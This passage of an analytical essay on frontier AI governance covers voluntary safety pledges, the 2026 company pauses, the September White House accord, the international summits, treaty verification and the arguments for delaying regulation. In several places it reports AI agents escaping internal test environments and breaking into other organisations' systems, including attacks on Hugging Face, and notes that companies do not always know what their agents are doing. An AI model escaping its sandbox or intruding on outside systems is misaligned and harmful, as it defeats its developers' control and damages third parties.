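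The two-company example doesn't predict any of this. Neither company had a binding agreement that the other would stop, and Anthropic had just given up its pledge to pause. One explanation is that the example's payoffs were wrong. It assumes that an unsafe model mostly harms other people, but a model that breaks out of its test environment can also harm the company that built it. Suppose that pressing on with such a model would lower the developer's expected payoff by 1.5 points. Keeping its promise would then get the developer 3 instead of 2.5 if its rival also kept its promise, and 1 instead of 0.5 if its rival didn't, so both companies would pause without any agreement.

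Those losses could come from lawsuits. Hugging Face had losses it could claim for. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies, and a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety. Those cases concern different harms, but the Meta award is 375 times the maximum fine under SB 53. If courts treat escaped agents the same way, ordinary liability could do more to make companies careful than the laws written for frontier AI.

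Reputation with customers and staff probably mattered too. A business is unlikely to give an agent access to its systems if the agent has broken into someone else's. Staff can leave, and OpenAI's employees had already influenced its leaders by objecting to Greg Brockman's political donations.

Security seems the simplest explanation for the September pause. OpenAI's network controls had failed, and continuing would have left its own systems exposed as well as everyone else's. If that is why it paused, the public benefited, but OpenAI wasn't making a sacrifice for the public good.

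The companies may also have paused because they feared the government would otherwise force them to, and a voluntary pause at least lets a company choose when it ends. The Commerce Department had already used export-control powers against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

We can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered, because most of what we know about the pauses comes from the companies. The pauses also don't show that companies would have kept their old pledges. Anthropic had promised to stop before a model became dangerous, while these pauses came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The August pauses were also short, and OpenAI began to release its Astra model on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like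 a bigger sacrifice, and it is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will give up a release when its own tests go badly.

### What the September accord requires

The day after Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, Brockman and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the July 2023 voluntary commitments, did not sign it.

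The accord is two pages long. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
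- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and all six will help decide what the auditors look for, because they will meet regularly to develop standards.

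Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair. Financial auditors work to common standards and can lose their licences, while the accord has no equivalent for AI auditors.

The follow-up has been quicker than in 2023. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors, form the internal teams and announce their plans for internal controls by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment about boards is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

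These deadlines fix one problem that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 pledges, that nobody could say what would count as keeping them. In January, it should be fairly easy to find out whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to find out what the auditor discovered, because the auditor reports to Meta's own board. If the findings stay private, a future study of the accord will have to give zeros to companies that may have done the work, as the study of the 2023 pledges did.

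### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

The case that pledges lead to law is fairly good. Anthropic says frameworks like its own helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, and Williams and Freund agree that they served as a foundation for all three. Legislators could require companies to publish a safety framework because several companies had already shown it could be done. The signatories of the September accord also acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn its terms into law.

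Pledges can also give politicians a reason not to legislate. Mike Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves, and the accord lets him say they are. The Senate talks on a safety bill had already stalled by the day of the signing, so the accord did not cause them to fail, but it could make them harder to revive. A senator who doubts the need for a law can now ask to see how the accord works first.

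Whether voluntary pledges lead to law seems to depend mainly on the legislature. In California, New York and the EU, where majorities supported some kind of law, pledges gave legislators a text to build on. Three years of pledges did not produce a federal frontier AI law in the US, but vetoes and divided coalitions would probably have prevented one even if the companies had promised nothing.

Pledges may have more influence on what a law contains. A legislature that starts from what companies already do will tend to require just that. SB 53, for example, lets companies decide what to promise in their frameworks. Anthropic now has a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge to pause, remained voluntary, and the company removed the pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

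## Why do international AI safety commitments stay non-binding?

At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments made promises too. It was the second of four AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain and before Paris and New Delhi. None of the four created a duty that a court or another government could enforce. The New Delhi text has less demanding safety provisions than the Bletchley one, although more than three times as many countries endorsed it.

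### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed at Bletchley that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they resolved to identify shared risks and build "risk-based policies", but accepted that national approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities, but no government promised to pass a law. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten of the countries and the EU met developers on the second day to discuss safety testing. China had signed the declaration but was not in this smaller group.

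Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul declaration in May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed neither. The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is the most specific text of the series. It lists two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. The leaders also wanted a network of public AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

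The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds and never uses the word "frontier". In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), "safe" is one of seven adjectives in one of six priorities. Other priorities include reducing digital divides and avoiding market concentration. *Paris Summit* (The Brussels Times, 2025) reported that China signed the statement but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text didn't address the harder questions about national security.

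All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) paired the declaration with "a $200 billion boost" in its headline.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Strongest commitment on safety | Main emphasis |
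|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | Identify shared risks and build national policies | Risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries, ministers from 27, and the EU; not China | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK | Keep addressing risks to information integrity | Access, sustainability and the public interest |
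| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Recognise the importance of security | Access, skills and growth |

The hosts' own priorities and the change of president in Washington probably mattered as much as any effort to win signatures by weakening the text. That explanation fits New Delhi, but the Paris text dropped the thresholds and the United States still did not sign.

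### Every state can refuse

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so foreign governments cannot impose one on the United States, however many of them agree. A US law, by contrast, binds even people whose senators voted against it. An international agreement that every state is meant to sign therefore has to be acceptable to the most reluctant one.

A useful treaty on frontier AI would not need 90 signatures. Trump said in November that the United States led in AI and China was second, and suggested that no other country was close, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. If he is right, a treaty between those two governments could cover most of the frontier.

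States will accept binding legal duties on AI if those duties are light enough. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding AI treaty for signature, and the United States, Britain and the EU all signed it. The treaty exempts national security and lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, so it requires little of frontier developers.

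### What inspectors would have to see

A government that accepts burdensome limits on AI wants to know that its rivals are obeying them too. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its electricity use is hard to hide, but neither satellite images nor electricity use shows what the chips are computing.

Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without outside testing. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. From outside, the data centre could look much the same if it spent those 29 days answering customers' questions instead.

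In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, so that inspectors could check whether they matched the training the developer had declared. This would require tamper-proof chips and inspectors whom both sides trusted near their most valuable models. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman similarly argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose a country's weaknesses. With AI, inspections could also leak the model itself to a rival.

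The agents that escaped in 2026 raise a further difficulty for international inspection. Virkkunen complained that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, foreign inspectors would know even less about those agents than the companies do.

### When a rival gains more

A deal that both sides could verify and that made both better off might still fail. In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also worry about relative gains, or how much a deal helps them compared with a rival. He expressed a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain and k is how much the state cares about the gap.

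Suppose a safety agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, and the United States subtracts k times the gap from its own gain, where k reflects how suspicious it is of China. If k is 0, the United States values the deal at 3 and signs. If k is 2, it values the deal at 3 − 2 × 2, or −1, and refuses. It starts refusing once k exceeds 1.5. If both countries gained 3, there would be no gap and they would sign however suspicious they were, so negotiators can sometimes rescue a deal by evening out the benefits.

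Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when many states are involved, because a state that turns down good deals falls behind those that accept them. But his argument applies least to a contest between two countries, which is roughly how Trump describes AI.

A joint pause would be especially hard to balance because the leader might fear helping the follower catch up, and the follower might fear being stuck in second place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead", so he would presumably distrust any pause that risked America's lead.

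### Putnam's two tables

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with their foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, companies and voters at another. Each country has a win set, the deals that could get enough support at home, and the countries can agree only if their win sets overlap. A narrow win set makes agreement less likely, but it can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject further concessions.

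In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, which pushes presidents towards promises that their successors can easily drop. This requirement has weakened climate agreements before. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits. Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December with such an exemption, and President Bill Clinton never sent it to the Senate. In 2015, American negotiators had a "shall" in the Paris climate agreement changed to "should", partly to avoid needing Senate approval. President Donald Trump has since withdrawn the United States from that agreement twice.

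Trump's own preferences seem to explain why he has no AI agreement with China better than the need for Senate approval does. He has never brought the Senate one to reject, and he could make an executive agreement without a two-thirds vote. Putnam allowed for negotiators who veto deals they personally dislike. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said both men wanted "moderate regulations", Frudd reports, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

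International negotiations can also make more rules politically acceptable at home. Trump has long insisted that regulation would help China, but this objection mostly disappears if China accepts the same rule. He might therefore find a joint rule easier to support than a purely American one, though Congress would probably still have to pass a law to impose it on companies.

### Would rules mean losing to China?

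The China argument against regulation is that rules would slow American developers, China would use the delay to catch up, and the damage would outweigh any gain in safety. This is a serious argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one against California's SB 53, because publishing a safety framework it already has cannot delay a company much.

Bessent makes a security argument for keeping American models ahead. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI. He said American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Keeping American models ahead would not have prevented that attack, though better controls on internal tests might have.

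Companies can also use the argument about competition with China as a respectable way to object to their own costs. One test is whether the people who make the argument also oppose selling China the best chips. Jensen Huang does badly on this test. In November 2025, when he still ran Nvidia, he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race and partly blamed new American state rules, yet he also wanted to sell chips to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson does better, because he cites China when he opposes a moratorium and also supports tighter chip restrictions. Bessent also takes the tougher side in the cabinet's dispute over China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

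The test isn't conclusive. Supporters of chip sales argue, as Trump did in November, that a cut-off would only speed up China's own chip industry. That argument could be true even if the motive for making it were bad.

China itself regulates AI by law. Since August 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. No US federal law imposes comparable requirements. DeepSeek became a serious competitor under these rules, so binding rules evidently don't prevent rapid progress, although Chinese companies might have moved faster without them.

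China's rules mainly restrict the content a model may produce, such as content that threatens the state. They exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's. Beijing softened its draft before adopting it, which suggests that it also worries about slowing its companies. China's example is therefore evidence against the claim that regulation must be ruinous, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept American-style audits for catastrophic risk.

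### The dialogue that began in September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments described the outcome differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's list of outcomes calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the "next exchange" in November (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*). Both accounts include a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents.

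China could speak of a "next" exchange because, according to its commerce ministry, the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks that month (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). However, American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Asked whether talks with Washington were enough for global governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

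It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue had been established but that he still "expected" to exchange methods of testing models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which would count as an exchange on a generous reading, but neither side's published remarks described it as a session of the dialogue.

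The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen also differ. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese state news agency described a broader proposal rather than an agreement, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details or date.

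Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement may have been possible because neither side expected it to put it at a disadvantage. Even on Bessent's account, the promise would be hard to check, because a software update could remove the human from a decision without outsiders seeing it. American law doesn't yet back the promise. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment in the military's use of AI, and neither has passed.

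### How the ozone treaty did it

The 1987 Montreal Protocol overcame all three obstacles. It limited CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0, and every UN member has since joined.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which made refusal expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and later got money too. Countries worried little that rivals would gain more than they did, because CFCs had little military value and large producers such as DuPont expected to sell substitutes. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country by far more than the roughly $21 billion cost, even if no other country took part.

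Anyone could measure the atmosphere, so violations of the Montreal Protocol could be detected without inspectors in the factories. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The ozone treaties offer defenders of the AI summits some encouragement, because they began with a vague agreement. The 1985 Vienna Convention set no limits, and governments added them in Montreal 30 months later. In the 27 months between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, however, the AI texts moved further from setting limits.

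A secret frontier AI training run leaves nothing that outsiders can sample, as they can sample the atmosphere for ozone-depleting chemicals. Frontier AI also has no substitute that offers the same commercial and military value without the danger. Governments disagree about how large that danger is, whereas the ozone negotiators had increasingly solid science and, from 1985, measurements of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

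Few companies make the advanced chips that frontier AI needs, just as few made CFCs, and this could help in reaching a binding agreement. The United States could offer China chips in return for inspections, much as the Montreal Protocol rewarded membership with trade. But the AI Overwatch Act would bar those sales if Congress passes it. Anyone who fears losing to China would also object, because the chips would help China catch up.

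## Could delay be the right decision?

Stalling a rule does harm only if the rule was worth having. Some opponents of frontier AI laws accept that the technology is dangerous but expect Congress to regulate it badly if it acts now. If they are right, some of the stalls since 2023 were good decisions, or at least turned out well by luck.

### Ball's case against a central regulator

Dean Ball made this case in 2025 in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He later worked in the White House as the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*.

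Most warnings about regulatory capture concern the regulated companies, but Ball worries at least as much about capture by professions that AI threatens, such as teaching and law. In Congress, these professions would have to win votes in public. A single agency with power over general-purpose models would give them what Ball calls a "legal chokepoint", where one successful lobbying campaign could hold the technology back. Lawyers, for example, might ask for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to review any legal advice an AI system gives. Ball accepts that these groups may defend their interests, but he thinks elected politicians should settle such conflicts and fears that politicians would leave the decisions to the agency.

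The danger depends on how much power the agency has. A regulator that could act only on catastrophic risk could do little for the teachers' unions. Ball's own plan includes a government commission, but he denies it broad power to make rules, to guard against the same problem. Congress could set the same limit on a central regulator by law, though a later Congress could remove it.

### Private regulators

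Under Ball's plan, the commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from civil lawsuits over harm from customers' misuse of their models. Ball compares developers to electricity companies, which nobody sues when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime.

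Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company that body had certified would then lose its protection. A developer would also lose protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover a model that escaped during the developer's own tests, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI.

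The idea is older than Ball's paper. Clark and Hadfield argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that public regulators move much more slowly than AI and lack the money to keep up. Their later version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), would require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, whereas Ball would let them decline.

Both versions let a developer choose the body that judges it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Ball suggests limiting how many of a private regulator's staff may come from the industry, but the regulator would still depend on developers for its income.

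California adopted part of the idea on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that SB 813 lets the state approve expert verifiers, and AB 1405 will require all AI auditors to register. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The AI Now Institute had criticized an early version of SB 813 for letting companies certify themselves and use the certificate to protect themselves in court. The final law says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Developers therefore get much less than Ball proposed to offer them, and may see little reason to volunteer for an audit.

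By June 2026, Ball wanted government-certified auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework, and he was not asking for delay. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports that he thought Trump's voluntary tests had quietly become compulsory, with no clear standard for passing them. His argument is a better case for a different kind of law than for no law.

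### Koonin's three constraints

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. But he doubts that they can restrain the development of more capable models worldwide.

Koonin's first reason is that rival countries cannot easily verify each other's promises. His second is that countries act in their own interest. They tend to comply with agreements while compliance is easy, he argues, and he cites the repeated failure of climate agreements to meet their aims. Open societies would comply visibly with an AI agreement, while closed ones could cheat. Finally, restraint would mean giving up benefits. Unlike renouncing nuclear weapons, limiting AI could deprive countries of better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. Koonin expects doctors, farmers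 and software developers to oppose such limits until the limits collapse.

Koonin exaggerates how easily anyone can reach the frontier. He writes that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight advanced chips about 990 years, at the speed assumed earlier for inspections. Ball's forecast that the cost of any given capability will fall about tenfold a year gives Koonin some support. If training costs fell that fast for three years, the same budget could train an equally capable model in about a year. A law that covers only the largest developers may therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it permanently.

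Koonin also wants America to stay ahead and calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication". Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that national security needs stronger regulation and that removing safeguards to win a race is self-defeating.

Yet Koonin would require American developers to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show those records to a government body. These requirements overlap heavily with SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. His paper is a serious argument against a global treaty or requiring a licence to release models, but a poor reason to delay either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

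### When waiting pays

Suppose Congress can pass a strict licensing law now or wait a year for better evidence about frontier models. There is a 50% chance that the models are dangerous enough to justify the law. If they are, the law is worth $100 billion, including $10 billion in its first year. If they aren't, the law costs $80 billion, because companies and officials will have organised themselves around it and repeal will be slow.

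Passing the law now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80, or $10 billion on average. If Congress waits, it learns whether the country needs the law, and passes it only if the country does. The country gives up the first year's benefit, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 90, or $45 billion on average.

Waiting also leaves the country unprotected for a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model causes $1 trillion of irreversible harm in that time, which the law would have prevented. That reduces the value of waiting by $10 billion, to $35 billion, so Congress should still wait. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $50 billion, so waiting is worth −$5 billion and Congress should act first. The two choices are equally good at 4.5%.

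| Assumptions | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of irreversible harm | $10 billion | $35 billion |
| 5% chance of irreversible harm | $10 billion | −$5 billion |
| 1% chance, but an unnecessary law costs only $10 billion | $45 billion | $35 billion |
| 1% chance, but no better evidence arrives | $10 billion | −$5 billion |

The last two rows show how much the case for waiting depends on its other assumptions. If Congress can easily repeal an unnecessary law, it should act now even when the chance of disaster is only 1%. The three-year limit in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have made a mistake easier to correct, but the FRONTIER Act leaves it out. If no evidence arrives during the year, Congress passes the same law later without having learned anything.

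Light rules can also produce the evidence that would justify or rule out heavy ones. A legislator who is unsure about licences therefore has a good reason to require incident reports first.

### What the wait has cost so far

Nobody knows how likely irreversible harm is. The breaches of 2026 caused no reported irreversible harm, but they make it harder to treat the chance as negligible. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments went wrong, though the total is a poor guide to how serious they were.

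MacCarthy and Beier stress that the models behind the breaches were still in development or testing. Defenders of delay have a fair point here. If Congress had written a law in 2023 focused on the release of new models, it could have missed the problem entirely. Legislators now know more about what to regulate, though they might have learned it sooner if federal law had required companies to report incidents.

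Without a statute, companies were still subject to government intervention, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the administration lifted the controls within weeks after informal negotiations. They call this reliance on laws written for other purposes "regulatory debt", which grows as officials add improvised fixes. They want a new expert agency, the opposite of Ball's remedy. The export controls were at least easy to reverse, but companies could not know in advance what the government would demand.

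The worked example also adds up gains and losses as if both fell to the same people. Sam Altman has said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and the freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted to pause AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. The second question combined AI development with data-centre construction, but the poll gives little support to the claim that the public has agreed to wait for regulation.

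### Safety work as a substitute for law

Ball fears a safety regulator would become too powerful. Some critics of the industry, many on the left, think safety work has helped companies avoid such a regulator.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe two ways a protective technology can also protect a company from the law. It can take an activity outside an existing rule, as when a company encrypts personal data and then argues that privacy law no longer covers the data. It can also influence rules that legislators have not yet written, and their main example of this is the evaluation of AI models.

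Companies describe their evaluations as rigorous when they promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, but call the science of evaluation "nascent" when legislators propose binding rules. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI urged the government in 2023 to help the science mature. More research then makes the voluntary promises look more scientific, while binding rules are still delayed.

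Companies can honestly hold both positions, because a test may be good enough to make a developer careful but too unreliable to justify a fine. Yew and Judge argue that legislators should also ask what a company gains by promoting the technologies, but they say they are not arguing that the technologies fail to protect people.

The voluntary system leaves companies with much of the control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that they write their own commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the results themselves. The September accord changed little about this. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Even Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, concedes in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that industry self-regulation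 can weaken political support for law.

The AI Now Institute goes further, arguing that concern about existential risk drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. That may be true of the 2023 summit season, but it explains the lack of frontier AI laws less well. Campaigners worried about catastrophe co-sponsored SB 1047, and much of the industry fought it. The criticism applies more to the companies' promises than to the safety movement as a whole.

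### Weak agencies and divided experts

A government can want a rule, face no decisive opposition and still be unable to enforce it. Ball's example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip export controls. Both parties often supported the controls, but in 2025 the bureau was short of money, relied on outdated computers and faced a possible budget cut.

MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, blames the lack of capacity on a decades-long effort by industry and its allies to dismantle the institutions that could govern technology. If she is right, weak agencies are partly a result of interest-group politics. Congress could also give the bureau more money, so its limited capacity seems to be at least partly due to a lack of political will.

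Money would not solve everything, though. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. Outsiders also lack the chips to do this work. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), warned that only people with access to computing power would soon be able to do the research needed to hold developers accountable.

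Safety tests for AI models may be inadequate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that regulators want something like a crash test for cars, but that no scientific test can yet verify an AI model's safety before release. This is a good argument against a licence that depends on passing such a test, but it does not justify assuming that unlicensed models are safe.

Experts also disagree about the remedy, so a senator who read their papers could reasonably be alarmed and still not know how to vote. Koonin's paper appeared alongside two others from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, and all three treat the danger as grave. Niall Ferguson wants arms control between the United States and China; Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues want a coalition to build defences; and Koonin doubts that a comprehensive treaty could work.

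The wrong rule can do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that adapts its technology. Weak rules that bind only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rules would, while suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. This result comes from a model rather than from real laws, but it is a reason to be wary of passing a token measure just to break a deadlock.

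### Telling caution from obstruction

Someone who delays for good reasons should be able to say what evidence they are waiting for. The European Commission did this when it tied its delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the missing standards, but Parliament and the Council then removed that link. British ministers gave reasons for delay that no new evidence about frontier models could have settled, such as the copyright dispute.

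People who want to wait for more evidence before regulating should help produce it. Koonin wants to do so through compulsory record-keeping and public funding for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave. The White House does worse, since it was still keeping its testing framework secret in September. Security may require keeping some test results secret, but that hardly explains hiding the whole framework.

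Objections should shrink when legislators address them, as Anthropic's did between SB 1047 and SB 53. The trade groups that still objected to SB 53's fines were bargaining over costs, and better science would not have settled that dispute.

Uncertainty should count against any decision that is hard to reverse, including a ban on regulation. If the evidence in 2025 was too weak for Congress to regulate frontier AI, it was also too weak to justify a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A cautious legislator could have let the states experiment and learned from the results. Supporters of the moratorium wanted to end those experiments, so they either had to be very confident that nothing would go badly wrong in a decade or needed a reason other than caution.
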